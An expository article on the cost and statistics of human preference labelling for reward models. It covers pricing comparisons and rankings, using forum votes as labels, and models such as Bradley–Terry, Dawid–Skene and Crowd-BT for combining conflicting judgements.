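- Five hours of paid training cost $100 per labeller. This adds $0.10 to each label if the person goes on to make 1,000 comparisons, and $1.00 if they leave after 100.
- If 15% of a labeller's questions are shared ones that other people also answer, only 85% of the paid time goes on new pairs. The cost of a new pair rises from $0.67 to about $0.78.
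- Writing down a first impression of each summary, at 20 seconds apiece, adds $0.22.

Researchers' time adds to the cost of labelling. Stiennon and colleagues spent a significant amount of it on keeping quality high, and a researcher's hour usually costs more than a labeller's. They usually bought only one label per pair so that they could label more pairs, although the majority vote of three labellers matched their own judgement more often than a single label did.

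Ziegler and colleagues also paid for labels they did not use to train their models, including answers to test questions and work by people who later failed those questions. They warn that in a short project these unused labels can easily cost more than the ones kept. In their longer runs the extra cost was modest, and a team can spread it over several projects by retaining its reliable workers.

The illustrative figure is consistent with the labelling time Stiennon and colleagues report. Their training set took "thousands of labeler hours". Each thousand hours equals 55 seconds per comparison, so even 2,000 hours would mean almost two minutes each. At $20 an hour, those 2,000 hours would cost $40,000 in wages. Actual wages may have varied between labellers, since 45% of the 21 who answered a survey were American and 30% were Filipino.

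### Judging several candidates at once

Because reading the source takes so much of the time, it makes sense to collect more than one judgement per reading. Suppose a labeller ranks four summaries from best to worst, spending 60 seconds reading the post, 60 reading the summaries and 60 ranking them. At $20 an hour, those three minutes cost $1.00. The ranking implies a preference for each of the six possible pairs, so the cost per pair falls from $0.67 to $0.17.

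The six pairs from one ranking of four candidates give less information than six separate comparisons could. If a labeller puts $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, the preference for $a$ over $c$ follows and adds nothing new. Four candidates have 24 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, while six separate answers could carry 6.

A labeller's mistake can also affect several comparisons in the same ranking. A labeller who wrongly believes that Comfortis failed may misjudge every pair in which one summary makes that claim, and one who prefers long summaries will favour them throughout the ranking. If six people each compared summaries of a different post, their comparisons would seldom share the same error, and the reward model would train on six posts instead of one.

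The instruction-following project used rankings on a large scale. Its labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). When the developers shuffled all these pairs together, the reward model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. With nine responses, each one appears in eight pairs, so a single pass through the shuffled data would train the model on the same text eight times.

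Their solution was to process all the pairs from one prompt together and average the loss. With $K$ responses, the loss for a prompt is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs. Each prompt then contributes one update and has the same weight in training. Without the division, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four, simply because it produced more pairs.

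Labellers can also give a partial ranking. In best–worst scaling, a method from survey research, they see a small set of items and pick only the best and the worst. If a labeller picks $a$ as the best of four summaries and $d$ as the worst, the two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of $b$ and $c$ unknown. These two are often close in quality, so forcing a choice between them might add mostly noise. The method saves more effort with longer lists but leaves more pairs unsettled. With nine candidates, it settles 15 of the 36 pairs.

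To score many candidates, researchers show them in overlapping sets and ask people to pick the best and worst in each set. A simple score is the number of times people pick a candidate as best minus the number of times they pick it as worst. To train a reward model, researchers can instead use the pairwise preferences that these choices imply.

The table compares four ways of judging summaries of the same post. It uses the reading times above and assumed decision times of 30 seconds to pick a winner, 45 to pick the best and the worst, and 60 to rank all four.

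| Task | Cost | Pairs settled | Cost per pair | Most information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two | $0.67 | 1 | $0.67 | 1 bit |
| Pick the best of four | $0.83 | 3 | $0.28 | 2 bits |
| Pick the best and worst of four | $0.92 | 5 | $0.18 | 3.6 bits |
| Rank four | $1.00 | 6 | $0.17 | 4.6 bits |

On these assumptions, a full ranking is the cheapest per pair and per bit, with best–worst scaling close behind. The order of the methods could change if people found ranking harder than assumed or became careless about the middle positions.

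Whether the extra pairs are useful depends on what the model is for. *Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (2022) considers a learner that only has to predict the best option for each input. It shows theoretically that such a learner can need just as many examples when every pair is compared as when only the best option is labelled. A reward model for reinforcement learning also has to score poor and middling summaries, so how the weaker summaries rank may matter more for training a summariser than for picking one answer.

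### Longer texts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) aimed to summarise whole novels, but most of their labels were for passages of around 600 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. They found that labellers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it, so a single comparison took about four minutes including the reading.

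Wu and colleagues usually asked for all three comparisons among three summaries. Sharing the reading time should have reduced the average to 2.3 minutes per comparison, but the measured average was 1.8. The extra saving probably came from labellers reading each summary only once, although it appeared in two of the three pairs. At $20 an hour, the price of a comparison would fall from $1.33 to $0.60. The researchers accepted that labels from the same passage would be more correlated.

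Writing a summary took four minutes on top of the reading, or 6.5 minutes in total. For a model trained on 5,000 written summaries, adding 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as adding 5,000 more summaries. By the researchers' timings, the comparisons would take about 150 hours and the summaries about 540. For a model trained on 10,000 summaries, adding 10,000 comparisons worked clearly better than doubling the number of summaries. At both sizes, comparisons therefore gave similar or better results in less time, but only as an addition to several thousand written summaries.

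Comparing summaries of whole books costs far more. Labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book, so the reading alone would cost over $240 at the illustrative wage. For their final evaluation, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 books and write a summary, which adds up to more than 1,000 hours. Each reader then rated summaries from several models, so that one reading could be used for many judgements. Two readers of the same book agreed on the relative quality of the models' summaries nearly 80% of the time.

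For training, the researchers avoided this expense by dividing the book into passages. A model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given for it, so the time they needed no longer depended on the length of the book. But they could not catch every error. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand, which the model summarised as a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but a labeller with only the passage would have little reason to object. Labellers also agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

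### Fact-checking and expert labellers

Sometimes most of the work is checking the candidates. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people verified part of a much larger collection of preferences between chatbot responses. They had to use a search engine when a comparison depended on facts, and have a language model run the code when it depended on computer code. They could also ask a language model for advice, but had to decide for themselves. Such rules should produce more accurate labels than a quick reading would, but also increase $t_{\text{decide}}$.

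Long research reports are slow to read and need expert judges. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected preferences on pairs of AI-written reports answering more than 5,000 research questions. They recruited 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, and had at least three judge each pair, which required more than 15,000 judgements.

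As an illustration, if a judgement took 12 minutes and an expert earned $50 an hour, each judgement would cost $10 and each pair $30. That is about 45 times as much as the pair of Reddit summaries, because each judgement would take six times as long, the wage would be two and a half times as high, and every pair would need three people. The whole dataset would cost $150,000 and take each expert almost 190 hours.

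Lv and colleagues also paid to have reports screened before the experts compared them. Human reviewers and a language model removed reports with obvious errors or muddled citations, and the experts saw only the two best reports for each question. The researchers wanted pairs of similar quality because a model would learn little about finer differences from an obviously uneven pair. They used the labels to train a model that writes scoring criteria for new questions. The researchers treated the labels as a one-off expense that would replace the recurring expense of having experts write criteria by hand for every question.

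## Can votes on question-and-answer sites stand in for paid labels?

Forum members vote on answers for free, so researchers can get a pairwise label at almost no cost by taking two answers to the same question and treating the one with more votes as preferred. These labels help train a preference model, especially when paid labels are scarce, but they do not fully replace paid labels. Votes depend on when an answer appeared and how earlier readers voted, as well as on its quality, and voters don't have to check whether an answer is true.

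### Turning votes into labels

A voter can vote an answer up, vote it down or ignore it, and can vote up several answers to one question. Because voters don't choose between two answers, researchers construct the comparison afterwards and need a rule for deciding which answer won.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic-based forums. Both comments in a pair reply to the same question or request, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Stanford intends the labels to reflect which reply is more helpful.

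A comment that has been visible for longer has had more time to collect votes. SHP therefore counts a comment as preferred only if it appeared later than the other one and still scored higher. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes this rule as a guard against favouring older posts.

| Score of the 10:00 reply | Score of the 14:00 reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
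| 40 | 60 | The 14:00 reply is preferred, because it won despite a late start |
| 60 | 40 | No label, because the four extra hours could explain the lead |

The rule discards many correct labels, since the earlier reply is often ahead because it is better. It also corrects only for time, not for the number of readers. If the thread became popular at 14:00, the second reply may have had the larger audience. The preferred reply in every pair is also the later one, so a model could in principle learn to reward signs of lateness, such as "as others have said".

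Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used forum data to train preference models before training them further on a smaller set of human labels. For Reddit, they labelled the comment with more upvotes as better. For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer a score that combined votes with the asker's decision to accept it:

$$\text{score} = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})\big) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if accepted}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

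An answer with a negative vote total scores −1. The logarithm makes the ratio between two vote counts matter more than the difference. An answer with 15 upvotes scores 4 and one with 7 scores 3, but answers with 1,000 and 800 upvotes both score 10, so the rule ranks them equally. Acceptance adds as much to the score as doubling the votes.

### How much evidence a vote gap provides

Votes of 5 to 3 and 500 to 300 have the same ratio, but the first is much weaker evidence that one answer is better. If two answers were equally good and each vote were equally likely to go to either, eight votes would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 3 about 73% of the time. Under the same assumptions, 800 votes would split at least as unevenly as 500 to 300 less than one time in a billion.

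An ordinary pairwise label treats both cases as certain. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replaced it with an estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the first text. If the two texts have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{v_1+c}{v_1+v_2+2c}$$

The constant $c$ works like $c$ imaginary votes added to each side, which pulls the estimate towards 50% when there are few real votes. The researchers used $c=1$, which worked best in their tests. The table shows the effect of a larger value.

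| Votes | Target with $c=1$ | Target with $c=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | 60% | 54% |
| 500 to 300 | 62% | 62% |
| 15 to 14 | 52% | 51% |
| 101 to 9 | 91% | 85% |

The last two rows come from an SHP thread in which a baker asks whether other people cut the sugar in recipes. The comment with 101 points explains that sugar balances the rich ingredients in a cheesecake. In the comments with 15, 14 and 9 points, people mostly say that they use less sugar too. A model trained on ordinary labels would learn to prefer the 15-point comment to the 14-point one as strongly as the 101-point comment to the 9-point one.

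With $c=1$, however, votes of 5 to 3 and 500 to 300 give almost the same target, because the formula depends mainly on how one-sided the vote was and much less on how many people voted. The underlying statistical model gives the first estimate a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points and the second under 2. Cho and colleagues used only the model's average because it made training more stable.

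To train on these targets, they changed the loss to

$$\text{loss} = -\hat{\theta}\log\sigma(r_1-r_2) - (1-\hat{\theta})\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)$$

This loss is smallest when the model's predicted probability equals $\hat{\theta}$, which happens when

$$r_1-r_2=\log\frac{v_1+c}{v_2+c}$$

With $c=1$, this is the difference between two Stack Exchange scores under the 2021 rule, apart from the base of the logarithm, the rounding and the bonus for accepted answers. Both methods therefore assume that doubling an answer's votes means about the same thing however many votes it already has.

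Cho and colleagues tested their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a text generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. After training on SHP, each generator answered 805 general requests, and GPT-4-Turbo compared its answers with those of the generator before preference training. The table shows how often the trained generator won. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

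| Training target | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for every preferred comment | 55.9% | 32.7% |
| 70% for every preferred comment | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| Probability estimated from votes | 57.1% | 55.4% |

For LLaMA, most of the improvement came from lowering the target to a fixed 70%. A fixed 90% target barely helped, with a win rate of 35.0%. Using vote counts instead of a fixed 70% added about three points to the win rate. For Pythia, vote-based targets did clearly better than a fixed 70%, but their lead over ordinary labels was small enough to be due to chance. Vote counts seem worth using, though the benefit was less consistent than the 23-point gain for LLaMA suggests.

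The formula also treats two separate vote totals as if voters had compared the comments directly. SHP's scores are upvotes minus downvotes plus one, so a comment with 10 points may have nine upvotes and no downvotes, or 109 upvotes and 100 downvotes. The formula treats these two comments the same, although the first attracted little attention and the second was controversial.

A wider gap in votes may not produce better training data. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained separate preference models on Stack Exchange pairs with different gaps. On RewardBench, the model trained on gaps of one or two votes scored 79.9, and those trained on wider gaps scored about 84 to 86. On RM-Bench, the model trained on the narrowest gap scored higher than the one trained on the widest, 75.2 against 71.1. But the researchers grouped pairs by the difference in votes, not the ratio, so the narrowest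 group could include both 2 votes against 0 and 202 against 200.

### What else affects votes

The calculation for 500 against 300 assumed that people vote independently, but they can see how others have voted. In a 2013 experiment, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote those comments up, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. One early vote can therefore lead to clearly different scores for two equally good answers, and some of the 500 votes may reflect the influence of the first few. SHP's timing rule doesn't prevent this, because a late comment can also get an early upvote by chance.

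Readers also upvote replies that are fun or interesting to read. One question in SHP asks why the same shower water feels different on the head and on the body. The top reply, with 6,018 points, explains that skin senses the flow of heat rather than temperature. A reply with 21 points says that nerves are unevenly spread and tells the asker to google "human homunculus". Another, with 9 points, describes how hair slows the heat down and holds cooler water near the scalp. Cho and colleagues consider the 21-point reply engaging but less clear, yet it would win a comparison with the 9-point one.

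They suspect that such votes affected their models. When they asked one model to classify the sentiment of a tweet about a "cheat-sheet paper", it replied that the paper was very good and that it agreed, but it didn't classify the tweet. This anecdote doesn't measure how much jokes or charm add to a reply's score.

*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly different qualities of a text are linked to winning a comparison. It used pairs from the AskAcademia subreddit in SHP-2, the successor to SHP, and paid comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each quality's score is the share of pairs in which the winning text had more of it, minus the share in which the losing text did. A score of 1 means the winner always had more of the quality, and 0 means no relation.

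On AskAcademia, addressing the core of the question scored 0.25, the highest of any quality, and giving additional helpful information scored 0.19. In the paid summary comparisons, matching the intent of the post scored 0.60. Votes were thus less closely linked to the qualities that the researchers could name. Voters may reward many different things, or more of the outcomes may depend on chance and exposure. The types of text also differ, so not all of the gap is due to voting.

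Longer replies tend to get more votes. Wang and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between length and votes on Stack Exchange. Cho and colleagues report that winning comments in SHP had an average length of 529 when the vote gap was large and 462 when it was small. A longer reply may deserve to win because its author put more work into it, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much of the effect is bias. Preference models trained on these votes can exaggerate the pattern.

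### The asker's choice and the crowd's favourite

On Stack Exchange, the answer the asker accepts can differ from the one with the most votes, because voters include later readers with other needs and experts who know a better method. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two signals in its dataset, grouping acceptance with verdicts by a single decision-maker, such as an editor, and votes with community judgements.

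Researchers who combine votes with the asker's choice of accepted answer have to decide how much weight to give that choice. Askell and colleagues treated acceptance as equivalent to doubling an answer's votes, while Wang and colleagues added one vote. If an accepted answer has 100 upvotes and a rival has 150, the accepted answer ranks higher under the first method and lower under the second.

| Rule | Accepted answer | Rival | Preferred |
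|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 | Accepted answer |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 + 1 = 101 | 150 | Rival |

Votes and the asker's acceptance can give opposite labels for the same pair of answers. Both rules are valid because they measure different things. There is reason to train a system on acceptance if it helps one person with one problem, and on votes if it serves a public archive. The two signals also influence each other. Until 2021, Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's programming site, showed the accepted answer first, so the asker's choice affected how many people saw each answer.

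Votes may also reflect preferences that are hard to put into instructions for paid labellers. Spangher and colleagues trained one model on the texts themselves and another on how well the texts met a long list of criteria that language models or programs could check. The first model predicted people's judgements better, and the gap was larger for community votes than for selections by experts. The gap also tended to grow with the number of people judging (correlation 0.46).

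The researchers tried to remove influences unrelated to the text, such as the time of day it was posted. They do not claim that the remaining gap reflects a shared sense of quality, so it is still unclear whether a model trained on votes learns good taste or only a forum's habits.

### Training on 15 million pairs

Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, first compared votes from three sites. For each question or post, they randomly picked two replies with different scores (upvotes minus downvotes). They collected 800,000 pairs each from Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Stack Exchange and Quora, then trained a separate 7-billion-parameter preference model on each site's pairs.

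The table shows the percentage of test pairs that the models ranked correctly. The first test uses the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot replies. In the second, the model must pick the reply that is factually or technically correct.

| Source of votes | Visitors' preferences | Correct replies | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, all topics | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
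| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |

The forum mattered much more than the topic. A model trained only on mathematics answers predicted general chatbot preferences as well as a model trained on all of Stack Exchange, and better than one trained on Reddit. Stack Exchange has stricter moderation than the other two sites, and its members may base their votes more on whether an answer works. However, the sampling rule that Wang and colleagues describe has no condition on posting time, so Reddit might have done better under SHP's rule.

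Filtering helped where the votes were poor. Removing pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the voters raised the RewardBench score for Quora from 69.0 to 85.4, but raised the score for Stack Exchange only from 84.4 to 84.9. The researchers did not filter the pairs for their main experiment because filtering replaces the voters' preferences with the reward model's.

They then collected as many Stack Exchange pairs as they could, about 15 million, and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The effect of more data depended on the kind of test.

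- Some tests contained a deliberate flaw, such as an inserted factual error or a well-written reply to the wrong question. Models of all three sizes improved steadily with more data.
- In tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics and programming problems, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest model improved on none.
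- When the test was to predict which reply people or GPT-4 would like better, more data did not help any of the models.

The last result may have arisen because voters and judges like different styles. The models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while visitors to Chatbot Arena often favour long, heavily formatted replies. When the researchers corrected for style, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but extra data still brought no improvement. The correction also made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose labels come from trained annotators. Style explains only part of the result, and the researchers do not settle what explains the rest.

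This limits how useful votes are for summarisation. Many choices between summaries resemble the third kind of test, because both summaries can be accurate and differ only in what they include. A model trained on technical answers may learn to spot an unsupported claim without learning whether readers would want a summary of a Reddit post to mention the bicycle.

Votes were more useful as preparation for training on other labels. Wang and colleagues took their 72-billion-parameter models, with and without training on votes, and trained them further on three other preference datasets. The smallest, HelpSteer2, has about 7,000 comparisons, and the largest, RLHFlow, has about 800,000. For these two, the table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly after correcting for style.

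| Further training data | Votes first? | Mathematics | Visitors' preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 comparisons | No | 69.9 | 64.8 |
| 7,000 comparisons | Yes | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| 800,000 comparisons | No | 79.4 | 68.1 |
| 800,000 comparisons | Yes | 83.0 | 68.9 |

With 7,000 comparisons, training on votes first added seven points in mathematics and two in predicting visitors' preferences. With 800,000 comparisons, the gains were about half as large. Even 15 million pairs of votes did not fully make up for having few other labels, since the model in the second row still did worse than the one in the third. Votes therefore help most when a project has little money for labels, but the project still needs some labels that reflect what its own users want.

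### Paid comparisons of answers to Reddit questions

OpenAI's WebGPT project, published in 2021, used paid labels for the same kind of question. Most of its questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. A language model searched the web, collected passages from the pages it found, and wrote an answer that cited them. Labellers then compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI released 19,578 of these comparisons.

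Oh and colleagues describe factual accuracy and usefulness as the basis of the comparisons. Because researching every topic from scratch would take far too long, labellers checked whether the cited passages supported the claims in each answer, and how strongly. They also considered whether the answer was coherent and useful before giving an overall preference. A claim could still be wrong if the web page was wrong, but a labeller would notice when a confident statement had no support. Reddit voters have no such list of passages to consult and would not be required to read one.

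On the WebGPT comparisons, Oh and colleagues found that people favoured answers that addressed the question and made no claims missing from the sources, but on AskAcademia they found no dominant quality. WebGPT's researchers had people compare their best model's answers, stripped of citations, with the top-voted Reddit answers to the same questions. People preferred the model's answer 69% of the time. So the most popular answer on a forum is often not the best one available, but this test doesn't show how often votes misrank the Reddit answers themselves.

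Checking sources makes each label expensive. If a comparison takes ten minutes, it costs $3.33 at the $20 an hour assumed earlier. The 19,578 comparisons would then cost about $65,000 in wages, and labelling a set as large as SHP the same way would cost almost $1.3 million. That is a lot to pay for questions where popular answers are usually accurate. It is easier to justify for medical or legal questions, where a plausible mistake can win votes and do harm.

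### Access to forum data

Far fewer forum answers can provide labels than the sites' size suggests. Wang and colleagues found that most Stack Exchange posts have only one reply and that many replies have no upvotes. A pair needs two replies with different scores, so these posts cannot be used to train a preference model.

People are also posting fewer new questions. In a 2024 study, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users had little access to ChatGPT or less use for it. They estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When people ask a chatbot instead, their questions don't get competing answers from experts or votes from later readers.

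Companies also now charge for data that used to be free. Askell and colleagues took their Reddit data from Pushshift, a public archive, but Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in 2023 and began charging for large-scale use of its data. In 2024, Reddit and Stack Overflow each signed agreements to supply data to Google and OpenAI. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, accusing it of training on Reddit content without permission. In October 2025, Reddit sued the search company Perplexity and several firms it accused of scraping its data.

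Researchers can still use older collections. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* has more than a million examples from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) builds its preference data from SHP's ELI5 questions and Stack Exchange answers. But votes in an old collection reflect what readers knew and wanted at the time. An answer that recommends a version of a programming library that has since become outdated keeps its high score, and a preference model trained on it will learn to favour answers that recommend that version.

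## How are conflicting labels combined, and when is a second label on the same pair worth buying?

When labellers disagree about a pair, researchers can count votes, fit one set of scores to all the labels, or estimate how far to trust each labeller. Methods that model more can correct more kinds of error, but they need more labels from each labeller. When training a preference model, a label on a new pair is usually worth more than another label on one that already has a label. Repeated labels become better value when pairs are expensive to prepare, or when researchers need to know how divided people are.

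A small example shows how the methods differ. Ana, Ben and Carl each compare three summaries of the same post, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Ana and Ben read carefully, while Carl picks at random.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Carl | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ or $b$ | $a$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ |
| $a$ or $c$ | $a$ | $a$ | $c$ | $a$ |
| $b$ or $c$ | $b$ | $c$ | $c$ | $c$ |

### Majority vote

The majority verdicts give the order $a$, $c$, $b$. Ana and Ben outvote Carl on the first two pairs, but they disagree about $b$ and $c$, so Carl's random choice decides that pair.

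Majority vote decides each pair separately, so the results may not fit any single ranking. For example, one labeller might rank three summaries $a$, $b$, $c$ from best to worst, another $b$, $c$, $a$, and a third $c$, $a$, $b$. Two of the three labellers then prefer $a$ to $b$, two prefer $b$ to $c$, and two prefer $c$ to $a$.

A second label can't overturn the first, because a majority vote of two either confirms the first choice or ends in a tie. But it does show which pairs the labellers disagree on. Buying a third label only for those pairs gives the same verdicts as buying three labels for every pair. If labellers pick the better candidate 82% of the time, the first two disagree on about 30% of pairs, so the average falls from 3 labels per pair to about 2.3.

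### One set of scores for all the labels

The Bradley–Terry model fits a utility for each summary using all nine labels at once. Summary $a$ won four of its six comparisons, $c$ won three and $b$ won two, which gives utilities of 0.47 for $a$, 0 for $c$ and −0.47 for $b$. The model predicts that people will choose $a$ over $b$ 72% of the time, and $a$ over $c$ or $c$ over $b$ 61% of the time, although the votes on all three pairs split two to one. Utilities always imply an order, so cycles cannot arise. But the model still counts Carl's labels as much as anyone else's, and it still ranks $c$ above $b$.

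Fitting the utilities requires a connected set of comparisons. If people compare $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$, but nobody compares a summary from one pair with one from the other, adding 10 to the utilities of both $c$ and $d$ doesn't change the predictions for the compared pairs, so the labels cannot show whether $a$ is better than $c$.

Even a connected set can fail to give finite scores. If $a$ wins every comparison, a higher score for $a$ always fits the data better, so the best estimate is infinite. The scores are finite only if, however the candidates are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Small datasets often don't meet this condition.

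The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on extreme scores. One version assumes, before any labels are collected, that utilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. After one win, the estimated chance that $a$ beats the same rival again is then 66%, and after three wins out of three it is 78%. Without the penalty, both estimates would be 100%.

A reward model depends less on direct links between candidates, because it scores every text with the same weights.

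The basic formula has no place for ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare Chinese paintings and let them declare a tie. One of their two ways of scoring the paintings used an extension by the statistician Roger Davidson, in which the probability of a tie is

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(u_a+u_b)/2}}{e^{u_a}+e^{u_b}+\nu\, e^{(u_a+u_b)/2}}$$

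The constant $\nu$ measures how readily people call a tie, and it is estimated along with the utilities. With $\nu=1$, ties make up 33% of answers when the candidates are equally good, 24% when their utilities differ by 2, and 12% when they differ by 4. A tie is therefore evidence that two candidates are close, so researchers don't have to discard it.

### Estimating how reliable each labeller is

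In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating error rates when nobody knows the right answers. For each person, it estimates the probability of each answer given the true one. When an interface shows two candidates in random order, this usually comes down to one number, the probability $q$ that the person picks the better candidate. If errors are independent, the best way to combine the votes is to give each one a weight of

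$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carl 50%. Their weights are 2.2, 1.4 and 0. Ana's vote for $b$ now outweighs Ben's vote for $c$, and Carl's vote has no effect. The probability that $b$ is better than $c$ is 69%, and the order becomes $a$, $b$, $c$. If Carl were right only 20% of the time, perhaps because he had mixed up the buttons, his weight would be −1.4. His vote for $c$ would then count as evidence for $b$ and raise that probability to 90%.

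In practice researchers rarely know these accuracies in advance. Dawid and Skene used expectation–maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between two estimates:

1. Start with the majority verdict on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each person's accuracy from how often they match the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more accurate people.
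4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This procedure would go wrong on the nine labels in the example, because three pairs are far too few to estimate a labeller's accuracy. Ben matches the majority on all three pairs, Ana on two and Carl on one, so the procedure would treat Ben as the most reliable and still conclude that $c$ beats $b$. If a labeller's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from three pairs has a standard error of 23 percentage points, even when the right answers are known. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 4 points.

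The Dawid–Skene method still treats each pair as a separate question. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, combines labeller accuracy with Bradley–Terry utilities. If labeller $k$ has reliability $\eta_k$, the probability that they choose $a$ is

$$P_k(a \succ b) = \eta_k\,\sigma(u_a-u_b) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(u_b-u_a)$$

At a utility gap of 2, a labeller with $\eta_k=0.9$ picks the better candidate 80% of the time. A labeller with $\eta_k=0.5$ picks it 50% of the time at any gap, so their labels don't affect the scores. In this model, good labellers are more likely to disagree when two candidates are close, so these disagreements lower their estimated reliability less than they would under Dawid–Skene.

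Crowd-BT has to assume that most people do better than chance, because the labels alone cannot distinguish a careful crowd from one that consistently picks the worse text. Changing the sign of every utility and replacing each $\eta_k$ with $1-\eta_k$ gives exactly the same predictions.

Researchers can also check a labeller without knowing any right answers. Zhao and colleagues showed each expert 30 pairs a second time, and the experts repeated their earlier choices on 78% to 93% of them. Zhao and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which an expert preferred one painting to another, that one to a third, and the third to the first. Cycles made up 0.1% to 4.5% of an expert's triples, compared with the 25% expected from random choices without ties. Both checks can expose careless work, but a labeller who always picks the longer text would pass them.

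### Estimating the reliability of ordinary users

Companies can collect preferences from users at almost no cost by occasionally showing two responses to a request and asking which is better. Users know what they wanted, but they don't have to read both responses, and a company can't easily add test questions to their private conversations. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's response more often than careless users.

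If the stronger model wins a share $\mu$ of comparisons by fully attentive people, their model gives user $j$ this probability of choosing it:

$$P_j = \tfrac12 + \eta_j\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right)$$

Here $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always reads carefully. With $\mu=0.74$ and 50 comparisons, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times and a random clicker about 25 times. An EM procedure estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then infers a probable value for each user. It uses only the record of which model won, not the text of the responses.

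A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if $\mu$ is 0.6, or mostly careless if $\mu$ is 1. To tell these cases apart, Cai and Li suggest that a company estimate $\mu$ separately by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs.

The method was tested on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. An existing reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. A language model was trained on labels from either all users or the 80% who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained model beat its starting version.

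| Models that wrote the responses | $\mu$ | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped whenever the two models differed in quality. When both responses came from the same model, attentive and careless users looked alike, so filtering could not separate them. A very large quality gap between the models makes users easier to assess, but Cai and Li warn that pairs with one very weak response can make poorer training data.

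The simulated users followed the behavioural model that the method assumes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on real people. A real user might prefer the weaker model because its answers are shorter, and the filter would treat that person as careless. Attentiveness probably also varies from one request to the next, as Cai and Li acknowledge.

These gains seem to conflict with Stiennon and colleagues' finding that leaving out their weaker labellers did not help. The difference is probably in who did the labelling. In one of Cai and Li's simulations, a fifth of users gave labels that matched the attentive choice only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for the rest. The Reddit project had already turned away people who performed badly in training, so even its weakest labellers provided useful information.

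### Similar texts and different tastes

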